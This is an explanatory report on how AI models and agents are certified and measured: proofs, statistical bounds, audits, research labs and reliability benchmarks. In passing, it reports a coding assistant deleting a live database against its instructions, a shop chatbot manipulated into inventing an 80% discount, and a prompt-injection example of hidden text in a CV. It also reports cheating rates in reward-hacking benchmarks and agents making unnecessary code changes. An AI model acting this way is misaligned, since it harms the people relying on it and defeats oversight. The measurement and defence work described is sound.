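# Certifying the reliability and security of AI models: what can be guaranteed and how it is checked

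## What does it mean to certify an AI model?

Certifying an AI model means producing a checkable statement, called a certificate, that a given version of a system has a given property, under stated conditions and with a stated strength. The usual alternative is a test score, where a developer publishes the percentage of a few thousand examples the model got right and others have to guess how it will behave on other inputs. A certificate removes some of that guesswork. How much it removes depends on the kind of certificate, because people use the word for three things. Computer scientists often mean a mathematical proof that a system behaves correctly on every input in some set. Others mean a statistical bound on how often it fails, calculated from randomly drawn tests. Regulators and standards bodies mean an official document in which an independent organisation attests that a product or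 company meets written requirements.

Most of these systems contain a neural network, which is a function from numbers to numbers. For example, a network might take the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, apply a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps, and output a score for each thing the photograph might show. Its behaviour depends on internal settings called weights, often billions of them, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Because nobody writes the function by hand, an inspector cannot find out what the network does with an unfamiliar photograph by reading its code.

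A large language model is a neural network that takes in a prompt, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The choice of token is usually partly random, so the same prompt can lead to different replies.

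An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, files or databases. When the model writes a request in the right format, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, stress that a company is then deploying a system that includes data, software, tools, memory and human oversight as well as the model, and that any of these can fail. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair goes wrong even though no single component has obviously broken.

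### Reliability and security

Reliability is the ability of a system to do what it should, over a stated period, under stated conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses roughly this definition, taken from an international standard, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). The conditions are those of ordinary use, where customers misspell things, databases time out and two people phrase the same request differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) breaks reliability down into a dozen metrics. It covers natural variation and incidental faults, and explicitly excludes deliberate attacks. One of its examples of unreliability is a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it.

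Security is the ability to keep working properly when somebody is trying to break the system. In NIST's account, it includes recovery from unexpected events as well as the means to avoid, resist and respond to attacks. The security engineer Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes a reliable program as one that can run on "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong at random. A secure program has to run on "Satan's computer", where an intelligent opponent makes things go wrong at the worst possible time. The second image comes from Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer*, which discusses exchanges of two to five messages between machines. Engineers kept finding flaws in well-known designs even of that size years after publication.

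Opponents matter for guarantees because they choose their inputs deliberately. If one message in a million makes a chatbot misbehave, ordinary customers will hardly ever send it, but anyone who discovers it can send it repeatedly.

A small British retailer seems to have had an assistant that was reliable but not secure, though every detail of the case comes from a Reddit post by the owner. The shop had used a chat assistant for more than six months, mainly to answer simple questions and take order details outside office hours, and by the owner's account it had worked well. The Hong Kong outlet Sing Tao Headline reports in *AI客服传「自作主张」生成两折优惠* (2026) that a customer then talked to the assistant for an hour on the pretext of testing its arithmetic, praised its answers, and steered the conversation towards discounts on a hypothetical order. The assistant generated a discount code that did not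 exist in the shop's system, at first for 25% off. The customer then "negotiated with the AI up to an 80% discount", as the owner put it in a quote published in Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*, placed an order worth more than £8,000, and threatened to go to the small claims court if the shop did not honour it. Six months of ordinary use had been a fair test of the assistant's reliability, but had provided almost no evidence of how it would respond to a customer determined to manipulate it.

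An attack on a language model can consist of ordinary sentences, as the customer's haggling did, and this is a large part of why these models are hard to secure. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database engine can keep commands separate from the data it stores, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from its text and makes no such separation. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in material that an agent reads while doing its task, which is known as prompt injection. His example is a job applicant who puts invisible text in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview.

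### What a certificate contains

Every certificate is based on a specification, an exact description of the property to be certified and the inputs it covers. The simplest specifications consist of a condition on the input and a condition on the output. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a small example for the function *f*(*x*) = *x*, which requires the output to be at least 1 whenever *x* is within 0.1 of 1. This specification is false because the input 0.99 meets the first condition but its output, also 0.99, fails the second. An input that shows a specification to be false is called a counterexample, and it is often more useful to a developer than the verdict alone because it can be used in debugging.

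Specifications for real networks have the same shape. In the notation of *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), slightly simplified, the claim to be settled is

*g*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≥ 0 for every *x* in *X*,

where *f* is the network, *X* is the set of inputs covered, and *g* is a score that is zero or more when the output is acceptable and negative when it is not. For an image classifier, *X* might hold every version of one photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount, and *g* might be the lead of the correct label over its nearest rival. Writing *g* down is easy there. It is much harder when the property is that a reply should be polite, or should follow company policy.

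The specification supplies the property and the inputs. A certificate also has to identify the system, which for an agent takes more than the model's name. Pan and colleagues tie any reliability claim to the exact configuration. If a developer changes the prompt, the model, a tool or the workflow, the old evidence may no longer hold, and someone must retest the affected parts. The certificate also has to state the strength of the guarantee (no exceptions, or fewer than a set number per thousand) and the method that produced it.

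A certificate also depends on assumptions, which readers tend to skip and which can invalidate it if they are false. For instance, a proof may apply to a network as mathematically defined, while the copy that a company runs computes slightly different numbers because of its hardware or settings. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) is about this mismatch. Finally, a certificate should make clear who can check it and whether they would need the code, the weights, access to the running system, or only trust in the signature.

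### Three certificates for a refund assistant

An online shop might use an AI agent for customer service. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and may issue refunds. The following examples show one certificate of each kind for this agent.

| | Proof | Statistical bound | Official attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | It never refunds more than the price paid | It breaks policy in under 1% of conversations like these | Its maker runs an audited management process |
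| System | One version of the code that pays out refunds | One version of the model, its instructions and its tools | The company, for the activities listed |
| Inputs covered | Every order and every refund request | Conversations drawn by a stated random rule | None; the object is an organisation |
| Strength | No exceptions | Under 1%, at 95% confidence | An auditor's judgement that the company meets the requirements |
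| Method | Mathematical proof | Random sample and a count | Interviews, documents, site visits |
| Assumptions | All refunds go through this code; the order records are right | The random rule matches real use; the grader recognises a breach | The auditor is competent and independent |
| Who can check | Anyone with the code and the proof | Anyone with access to the assistant and the rule | Mainly the body that issued it |

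The refund limit is easiest to prove outside the language model. The model can only submit a refund request. A few lines of ordinary code add the requested amount to whatever the shop has already refunded on that order, and reject the request if the total exceeds the price. A proof about those lines gives a worst-case guarantee, meaning one that holds for every input in the stated set. It holds whatever the model writes, even if a user has manipulated the model with flattery, so it supports both reliability and security within its narrow scope.

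The specification still allows many failures. The assistant could refund goods that nobody returned, or turn away customers who are owed money. It would satisfy the specification even if it refused every refund, or if it invented an 80% discount code, because a discount is not a refund. If the specification limited each refund rather than the total refunded on each order, the assistant could pay back the full price twice. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) calls this distance between the encoded property and the intended one the specification gap, and leaves it to governance and risk management, since a certificate can only establish what somebody encoded.

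A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network has a given property. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a scheme in which a verifier gives one of three answers: the property holds, it is violated, or unknown. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts. (Definitions differ a little in the literature, mostly over whether a false alarm counts against soundness or completeness.) Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. More useful incomplete verifiers estimate a set that includes every output the network can produce, and possibly others. If every output in the set is acceptable, the property holds. If some are not, the question stays open, because the network may never produce those outputs.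 Unsoundness is worse than incompleteness because it can lead a verifier to certify something false, rather than just leave a question unanswered.

A statistical guarantee starts from a prompt distribution, the rule for drawing test prompts at random. The usual procedure for language models, described in *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), is to draw *N* prompts independently from the distribution, count the *k* acceptable responses, and use the two numbers to calculate a range for the true rate at a chosen level of confidence. For the refund assistant, the shop might draw customer requests at random from last month's records, run each in a test copy of the shop, and have a person mark any breach of policy. Suppose the shop decides in advance to test 299 conversations and finds no breach. An assistant that broke policy 1% of the time would have no breach in 299 independent conversations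 with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%, and for a worse assistant the probability would be even lower. The shop can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below 1%.

This guarantee covers far more of the assistant's behaviour than the refund limit does, since "policy" can include discounts, tone and wrongful refusals, but it is weaker in other ways. At 20,000 conversations a month, a rate just under 1% still allows almost 200 breaches, and the bound counts a £5 mistake the same as a £5,000 one. The bound may not hold during the Christmas rush, when requests may be very different from last month's. It also does not apply to a customer who sets out to trick the assistant, because he is not a random draw from the records. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that a statistical certificate has value as evidence only if a legitimate process set the acceptable failure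 rate beforehand; sampling cannot supply that rate. One advantage of the certificate is that an outsider with the sampling rule can rerun the test and may overturn the result.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from two international standards bodies, defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements, and an attestation as the statement issued afterwards. A company's attestation to its own work is called a declaration. Only a third party, independent of the provider and with no interest as a user, can issue a certification. The object can be a product, a service, a person or an organisation, so an official certificate could in principle rest on a proof or on a statistical test of the assistant itself. The management-process certificate rests on neither. An auditor might confirm that the company assigns responsibility for risks,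 logs complaints and reviews changes before release, and the certificate would remain true even if the assistant then overpaid a customer. ISO/IEC also note that an attestation does not in itself give a legal or contractual guarantee. The official system provides for repeated checks, called surveillance, and lets the issuing body suspend or withdraw a certificate when its holder stops meeting the requirements. A proof about the shop's refund code stops applying to the system in use when the shop replaces that code, without anyone having to withdraw it.

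*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) rejects ranking proof above other guarantees, because logical, statistical and procedural guarantees differ in kind. A proof of a narrow specification is not stronger than a statistical bound on a broad one. The guarantees can be compared when the specification is the same. If a sound verifier must approve each piece of work before it goes out, no work that violates the specification gets through, which is better than any failure rate above zero. However, the verifier may also reject most of the good work. A shop that used such a verifier for refunds would never overpay, but it might refuse many valid claims.

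## Who works on reliable and secure AI, and how has their agenda changed?

Some of the earliest work on certifying neural networks came from people who had spent years analysing ordinary software, such as Martin Vechev, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich. SPLASH's *Martin Vechev*, a conference profile from 2015, lists him as head of the "Software Reliability Lab". His interests there include program analysis (working out what a program can do without running it on every input), program synthesis (generating programs automatically, for instance from examples) and concurrency. The group is now called the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab). The early entries in its long news archive cover topics such as bugs that appear only when events arrive in a particular order, and neural networks appear only in much later entries.

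The SRI Lab entered the field with *AI2*, a 2018 paper by Vechev and five co-authors. It applied abstract interpretation, a program-analysis technique that follows whole sets of possible values through a program instead of one value at a time. The technique works on a trained network because the network is a program made of arithmetic. The lab also released a verifier called ERAN, the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Deep Neural Nets. The programme grew quickly. By 2021, according to the papers collected in the lab's *Safe Artificial Intelligence*, its members had published certification methods for rotated and shifted images, generative models and fairness, as well as one that ran on graphics chips.

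Certification is now one of many research topics at the SRI Lab. The lab describes its emphasis as large language models: how to control them, keep them secure and private, evaluate them reliably, and use them for mathematics and code. It also lists watermarking (hidden signals that identify machine-made content), AI regulation and the privacy of models trained on data that stays with its owners. Robustness and fairness certification come near the end of the list, just before quantum computing. None of the four newest papers on the lab's home page in 2026 has certification in its title. Recent work still involves proofs, but often the AI writes them rather than being their subject. For example, the lab's latest code releases include work on agents that write proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

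### What the lab teaches

The SRI Lab's course has changed less dramatically. In 2017, it was about reliable and explainable models and covered program synthesis and probabilistic programming. It was later called "Reliable and Interpretable Artificial Intelligence", a name the lab has since dropped. Syllabuses from 2019, 2023, 2024 and 2025 allow a rough count of the sessions.

| Autumn | Sessions | On certifying networks | Mainly on language models |
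|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | about 6 | 0 |
| 2023 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| 2025 | 13 | 4 | 4 |

Three of the four certification sessions in 2025 covered worst-case proofs and training networks so that these proofs succeed. The other covered randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input to derive a guarantee that holds with high probability. The four sessions on language models covered attacks and defences, privacy and the security of agents, watermarks, and evaluation. The term ended with a guest lecture, "Beyond AI Governance", by LatticeFlow, one of the lab's spin-off companies.

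Proofs take up just under a third of the course. The recently added sessions on language models mostly replaced two lectures on fairness and separate lectures on regulation and on logic. The number of certification sessions had already fallen from about six to four by 2023. A syllabus may lag behind the research agenda, since lecturers tend to keep material with good exercises and clean mathematics after their own work has moved on. Still, students in Zurich evidently have to learn how to prove something about a small network before they learn how to evaluate a large one. The proportion of proofs is lower at the University of Pennsylvania, where the first eight weeks of *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026) include one lecture on formal verification and four on calibrating a model's confidence or quantifying its uncertainty.

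Individual researchers changed topics faster than the syllabus did. Mark Niklas Müller led the lab's work on provable guarantees for two years and helped organise the 2022 edition of VNN-COMP, an international competition in which verifiers tackle the same set of problems. All six papers that Müller lists for 2022 are about certification or verification. Only two of the eight for 2024 are, and the others include benchmarks for coding agents and ways to detect that a language model has seen its test questions in training. Three of the four papers for 2025 are about certification, possibly because papers take time to appear. The only 2026 paper listed tests whether instruction files help coding agents. Müller is now chief technology officer of LogicStar, another of the spin-offs.

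### Other groups, by the guarantee they pursue

The strongest continuing programme on proof is probably Huan Zhang's at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. His team develops α,β-CROWN, a verifier that won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, which lists robotics, control and power systems among its applications. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how a verifier should choose the next case when it splits a hard problem into smaller ones. Its co-authors include Zhang and two long-standing researchers in the field, Guy Katz and Clark Barrett.

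Gagandeep Singh, at the same university, received his doctorate from ETH Zurich in 2020, where he worked with Markus Püschel and Vechev and co-wrote many of the lab's certification papers. Singh contrasts the formal guarantees his group seeks with an approach he labels "IT WORKS". His group still builds verifiers, but for language models it has largely turned to statistical guarantees, in which a random sample takes the place of a proof. *Lumos*, the source of the sampling procedure described earlier, comes from this group. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, by Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, bounds the probability that a model gives unbiased answers to prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026), does the same for correct answers, including in precision medicine. The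 group also still works on formal guarantees. In *SEVerA*, Banerjee, Xu and colleagues seek them for agent programs that a language model writes and then improves.

Florian Tramèr's Secure and Private AI (SPY) Lab at ETH Zurich often designs attacks to find out how badly a system can behave. A successful attack disproves any claim that the system resists attacks of that sort, but a failed one proves very little, since the next may work. The group has also looked for defences that do not depend on the model resisting attacks. Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* describes CaMeL, a 2025 system by Tramèr and collaborators that controls how an agent reads and acts on data, and that resists nearly all known prompt-injection attacks.

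Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their colleagues at Princeton concentrate on measurement. Their work includes the dozen reliability metrics of Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues. ML Anthology's entry for Benedikt Stroebl, a frequent co-author, lists *AI Agents That Matter* and a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The results of such work are usually averages over a fixed set of tasks. They are useful for comparing systems, but without a sampling rule they are not statistical guarantees.

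Other European centres are harder to classify. *Reliable Security Guarantees*, from the German information-security centre CISPA, sets out a programme for using proofs to eliminate whole classes of attack, but it covers software and systems in general, not AI models specifically. RISE, a Swedish research institute, is trying to bring verification of AI models into industry, and has chosen control systems for machines, robots and manufacturing as its test case. ELSA, a European network for secure and safe AI, devotes a case study in its research agenda to language models, chatbots and assistants.

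Funders have spread their money across these approaches. The US National Science Foundation gave Singh an early-career award in 2023 for incremental verifiers, which reuse earlier work when a network changes. It gave Zhang an early-career award in 2026, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Huan Zhang*. The Swiss innovation agency funded evaluation, giving LatticeFlow AI about $3 million in 2024 to link governance requirements with technical tests. The project was one of 33 chosen from 373 applications. Schmidt Sciences, a private funder, supports both Zhang's work on verifiers and Tramèr's work on agents.

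### What the spin-offs sold

The SRI Lab counts six spin-off companies. One, NetFabric, works on computer systems, and the other five give a rough idea of which guarantees people will pay for.

On his page at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, Vechev describes DeepCode as a system that learned to detect security violations and errors in programs. It points to likely mistakes, but a clean result does not prove that none remain, so it offered no guarantee in the strict sense. Snyk, which sells security tools to software developers, bought DeepCode in 2020. INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia that Vechev founded, puts the resulting product's revenue at more than $100 million a year.

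ChainSecurity, which started in 2017, did sell proofs as part of its audits of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money under fixed rules. According to PwC Switzerland (2020), its tools could formally verify that a contract followed its own business logic, and it had worked with more than 75 blockchain companies by the time its team joined the accounting firm. The lab calls this an acquisition, while CoinDesk's *PwC Switzerland incorporates ChainSecurity team to expand blockchain audit tools* describes the hiring of seven engineers as "an acquisition in all but name". ChainSecurity now sells audits under its own name again. Smart contracts are ordinary code with no neural network, and they suit proof unusually well because they are short and do exactly what their code says. A single error can cost millions, so customers have good reason to pay for certainty.

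The companies that deal with AI models sell other products. Invariant Labs, founded in 2024, built Guardrails, which Tech.eu's *Snyk acquires AI security pioneer Invariant Labs* (2025) describes as a security layer around language models and agents. Snyk bought this company too, and SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025) reports that the price was not disclosed.

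LatticeFlow started in 2020 to make models robust. The SRI Lab lists its chief executive, Petar Tsankov, as a co-author of *AI2*, a co-founder of ChainSecurity and a co-author of COMPL-AI, a set of tests based on the EU's AI Act. In July, LatticeFlow AI (2026) launched a platform that combines evaluations for particular uses, simulated attacks and continuous monitoring, and links the results to more than 40 governance frameworks. Its customers include the software company SAP.

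When LogicStar launched, according to INSAIT, it was building agents to find and fix bugs without manual intervention. It now helps companies build coding agents and measure them against what later happened to the code. For one customer, it traced 51 severe bugs and found that the customer's AI reviewer had caught 58% of them, a human had caught another 22%, and the remaining 20% had reached users. These figures are useful to the customer, but they are not a statistical guarantee, because they come from a small sample of one company's past bugs and were published without a confidence level. LogicStar argues that measurement has to be independent of the thing measured, and points out that it sells no model of its own. However, it is only partly independent, because it builds agents for the customers whose agents it measures.

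None of the five companies has worst-case proofs about neural networks as its main product. Such proofs are available in commercial software, since MathWorks offers an interface to α,β-CROWN in MATLAB, which engineers use to design control systems. But five companies from one lab are a small sample, and a company's product reflects what buyers ask for. A bank that must show a regulator evidence under a named framework will buy that evidence, even if a proof would be more informative.

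### Why evaluation gained ground, and who objects

The agenda changed partly because people wanted guarantees about different kinds of systems. *AI2* and its successors dealt mostly with classifiers, where the property can be stated in one line and the inputs are slightly altered pictures. By the mid-2020s, the systems in wide use wrote text and operated tools. Li's *Certified Trustworthiness in the Era of Large Language Models*, an outline for a 2025 conference talk, reflects this change. Its first half surveys methods with computable worst-case guarantees for earlier networks. Its second half, on language models, covers jailbreaks, benchmarks and the difficulty of evaluation, and ends by "envisioning" certified methods, with some preliminary results. Researchers who wanted to draw conclusions about the new models right away had to measure them, attack them, or put controls around them.

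Zhang's team argues in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) that "testing isn't enough, we need formal proofs of safety", and gives autonomous driving and medicine as examples. The team concedes that verification is slow and that no known algorithm solves the general problem quickly in every case, so it works on making verifiers faster. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes to extend such proofs to AI systems in general by combining a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the system against both. The British agency ARIA has funded related work under the name Safeguarded AI. The proof would then depend on the model of the world being accurate. CISPA acknowledges a similar problem in ordinary software, where proofs too often rest on abstract models that leave gaps.

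Apostol Vassilev, an AI security expert at NIST, says in LatticeFlow's launch announcement that AI governance is no longer "a static verification problem", because nobody can build flawless, permanent defences around these systems. He wants constant measurement and control while they run. The announcement advertises a product that does this, and he is criticising periodic paper reviews more than mathematical proof. But his argument also applies to proofs, because companies now change their models, prompts and tools so often that a proof may be out of date within weeks. Incremental verifiers would help if they could handle models of this size.

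The two camps partly have different systems in mind. A controller in a power system has a few numerical inputs and a limit it must never cross, so someone can write the specification, and one failure may be intolerable. A coding agent has no such specification, but a team can usually undo its mistakes, so a measured failure rate can reasonably guide how much human review to keep. An agent that reads email from strangers and can also spend money is a harder case. Nobody has a full specification of what it should do, and, as with the refund assistant, a measured failure rate does not account for attackers. Work such as CaMeL addresses this case by trying to limit what the agent can do after someone has fooled the model.

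## How reliable are current AI agents when reliability is measured?

Developers usually publish an agent's accuracy, the share of tasks it completes when it tries each one once. Two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. Suppose both complete 60 tasks out of 100. The first succeeds on the same 60 every time, so a company can give it those and leave the other 40 to people. The second has a 60% chance of completing any task on each attempt. In five attempts at a given task, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, but it has only about an 8% chance of succeeding all five times.

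Rabanser and colleagues designed their dozen reliability metrics to reveal differences like this. They surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other safety-critical industries judge reliability, and found four recurring concerns, which became the four dimensions in the table. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
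| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether the attempts use the same kinds of action |
| | Action order | Whether they use them in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady the cost and running time are |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much survives when data formats or field names change |
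| | Prompt | How much survives when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the real success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier score | Both of these at once, from the squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
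| | Harm severity | How mild the breaches are when they occur |

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run an agent several times on the same task and calculate its success rate *p*. The score for that task is

(2*p* − 1)²,

and the agent's overall score is the average across tasks. With four successes in five runs, *p* is 0.8, so 2*p* − 1 is 0.6 and the score is 0.36. Three successes in five give just 0.04. Five out of five and none out of five both give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)². Five runs are few, however. An agent that succeeded or failed by the toss of a coin would average 0.2 over many tasks, not 0, so low scores look slightly better than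 they should.

The robustness metrics are ratios, so an agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when requests are reworded scores 0.75, the same as a weaker agent that falls from 40% to 30%. For predictability, the difference between the first two metrics matters most. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help someone decide which answers to check.

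### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and tau-bench. GAIA consists of questions that most people can answer but that take several steps, such as finding a fact on the web and combining it with figures from a spreadsheet. The agents attempted 165 of these questions, the benchmark's validation split. In tau-bench's airline tasks, a simulated customer asks the agent to change, cancel or refund a booking, and the agent succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

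Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to zero to minimize randomness in how the model picks each token. Results still varied between runs, for reasons such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers. An agent running at a higher temperature may be less consistent than these tests suggest.

For the robustness tests, a language model rewrote each request in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and incomplete sentences typical of real users. Other runs used different date formats and data field names, or included deliberate tool failures. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model, called a judge model, then checked the record of the run for broken rules.

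### What improved and what did not

Over two years, agents' accuracy improved rapidly, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA, perhaps because tau-bench gives agents a fixed set of tools while GAIA requires them to use the open web.

Calibration improved noticeably, with Anthropic's Claude models doing best, but most agents remained badly overconfident on tau-bench. Discrimination, the ability to assign higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones, improved somewhat on tau-bench but stagnated on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models. For most models on tau-bench, setting aside the lowest-confidence answers raised accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random. A company that sent only low-confidence cases to its staff would therefore gain little by doing so.

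Newer models also broke fewer rules, and most of the remaining breaches were of low or moderate severity. The most common were wrong charges and refunds. A limit written in ordinary code, like the one for the refund assistant, would prevent some of these errors whichever model the company used.

Outcome consistency stayed low in every model. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action across runs but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and doesn't always use the same one.

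Robustness scores were close to the maximum for tool faults and changed data formats, but the fault test may have been too easy. It selected 20% of tool calls for a fault, yet in the published pseudocode the test software retries each of these calls up to three times, with a rising chance of success. The agent would therefore have to deal with a failure in only about 2% of calls. Scores were lower when the request was reworded, particularly on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question can start an entirely different web search.

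### Safety scores and faulty answer keys

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the worst failures are rare, and an average would hide them. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. They treat safety as a hard constraint instead, so that high scores on the other measures cannot make up for a decline in safety.

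Their separate safety score has some of the same weakness. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a breach and the average severity of those breaches. An agent that does the maximum harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with minor breaches in 4% of tasks, because a minor breach has a weight of a quarter. Anyone choosing between the two would need the breakdown by severity, which the researchers also publish for tau-bench.

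The faulty tau-bench tasks show how much a measurement depends on its answer key. Accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full benchmark, and predictability and safety improved for almost every agent. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence will look overconfident if its answer is marked wrong because of an error in the key. Consistency did not improve as dependably. This makes sense because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times gets full marks for consistency even if all five answers are marked wrong.

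### Would a more capable agent be reliable anyway?

At any accuracy below 100%, two agents with equal scores can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed group of tasks that its owners can identify and stop assigning to it, while the other fails on different tasks in every run. Rabanser and colleagues accept that developers could get reliability by concentrating on capability if agents reached perfect accuracy, because an agent that completed every task would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence each time. But they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

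Under the consistency formula, an agent whose accuracy over all its runs is *a* must have an average outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0.96 at 99% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.04 at 60%. The objection is therefore strong for narrow jobs that agents already do almost perfectly, but weak for the much larger number of jobs that they get right most of the time. Even at 99%, the minimum applies only to the conditions tested, and the agent might do much worse when requests are reworded. The 1% of runs that fail might also include serious errors, such as deleting a database.

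How much an agent's unreliability matters depends on whether someone checks its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a good assistant to a programmer who reads everything it writes, but it would be a poor choice for issuing refunds unsupervised.

### Newer models

Models have become considerably more capable since the Princeton tests, but the published figures on their reliability are patchier. OpenAI reported one measure of consistency when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of financial and business analysis using real spreadsheets and reports. Its accuracy across all attempts could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it got the remaining questions wrong every time,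 to 92.5%, if it missed each of them only once. Either way, someone who needs the right number every time could not have relied on it for the other 37.5% of the questions.

Other recent tests look for cheating, also known as reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Cheating can inflate any accuracy score, because an undetected cheat counts as a success. The security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, one of them on cheating. In that benchmark's 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). These models were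 all on sale at the same time, so how often a buyer's agent cheats can depend heavily on which model they choose.

In a passage quoted by TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says it wants the cheating rate to be very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat "many times a day in ordinary work". Arithmetic supports this. If an agent cheats at 0.8% of opportunities, independently each time, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 opportunities is about 55%. At 4.1%, the chance is more than 98%.

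The rates also depend heavily on the scenarios. Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, compared with Gray Swan's 4.1%. It was still the most honest model on CheatBench, where the runner-up cheated 39% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Mantas Mazeika, who co-authored CheatBench, says instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating, so the wording of a test presumably affects its result too.

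Detection is another source of error. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search its test records for actions that break the rules. AISI checked this monitor against cheating that people had found by hand, but warns that the monitor may still miss cases, so AISI's figures are lower bounds.

An agent with a low cheating rate can still fail to do what its user wants. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user asked for. He also thinks it is good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, and he worries about reward hacking, even though the model did best in Gray Swan's test. His post combines one user's judgement with other people's reactions, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled test. But it covers ordinary requests,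 where nobody has set up a loophole and the difficulty is knowing what would count as success.

### Coding agents that repair working code

A reliable agent knows when to do nothing, but most benchmarks don't test this because every task in them requires some action. In March 2026, ETH Zurich's SRI Lab published an experiment in which coding agents received reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, apart from tests and documentation. No model did so in much more than half of cases, and most did so in under 30%. Most agents never checked the latest entry in the project's history, which recorded the fix.

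In May, the lab and LogicStar followed this up with a larger study, *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects, and applied the correct fix to each before the agent started. The five models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Stale reports are common, and the researchers cite an estimate that duplicates can make up to 49% of all bug reports.

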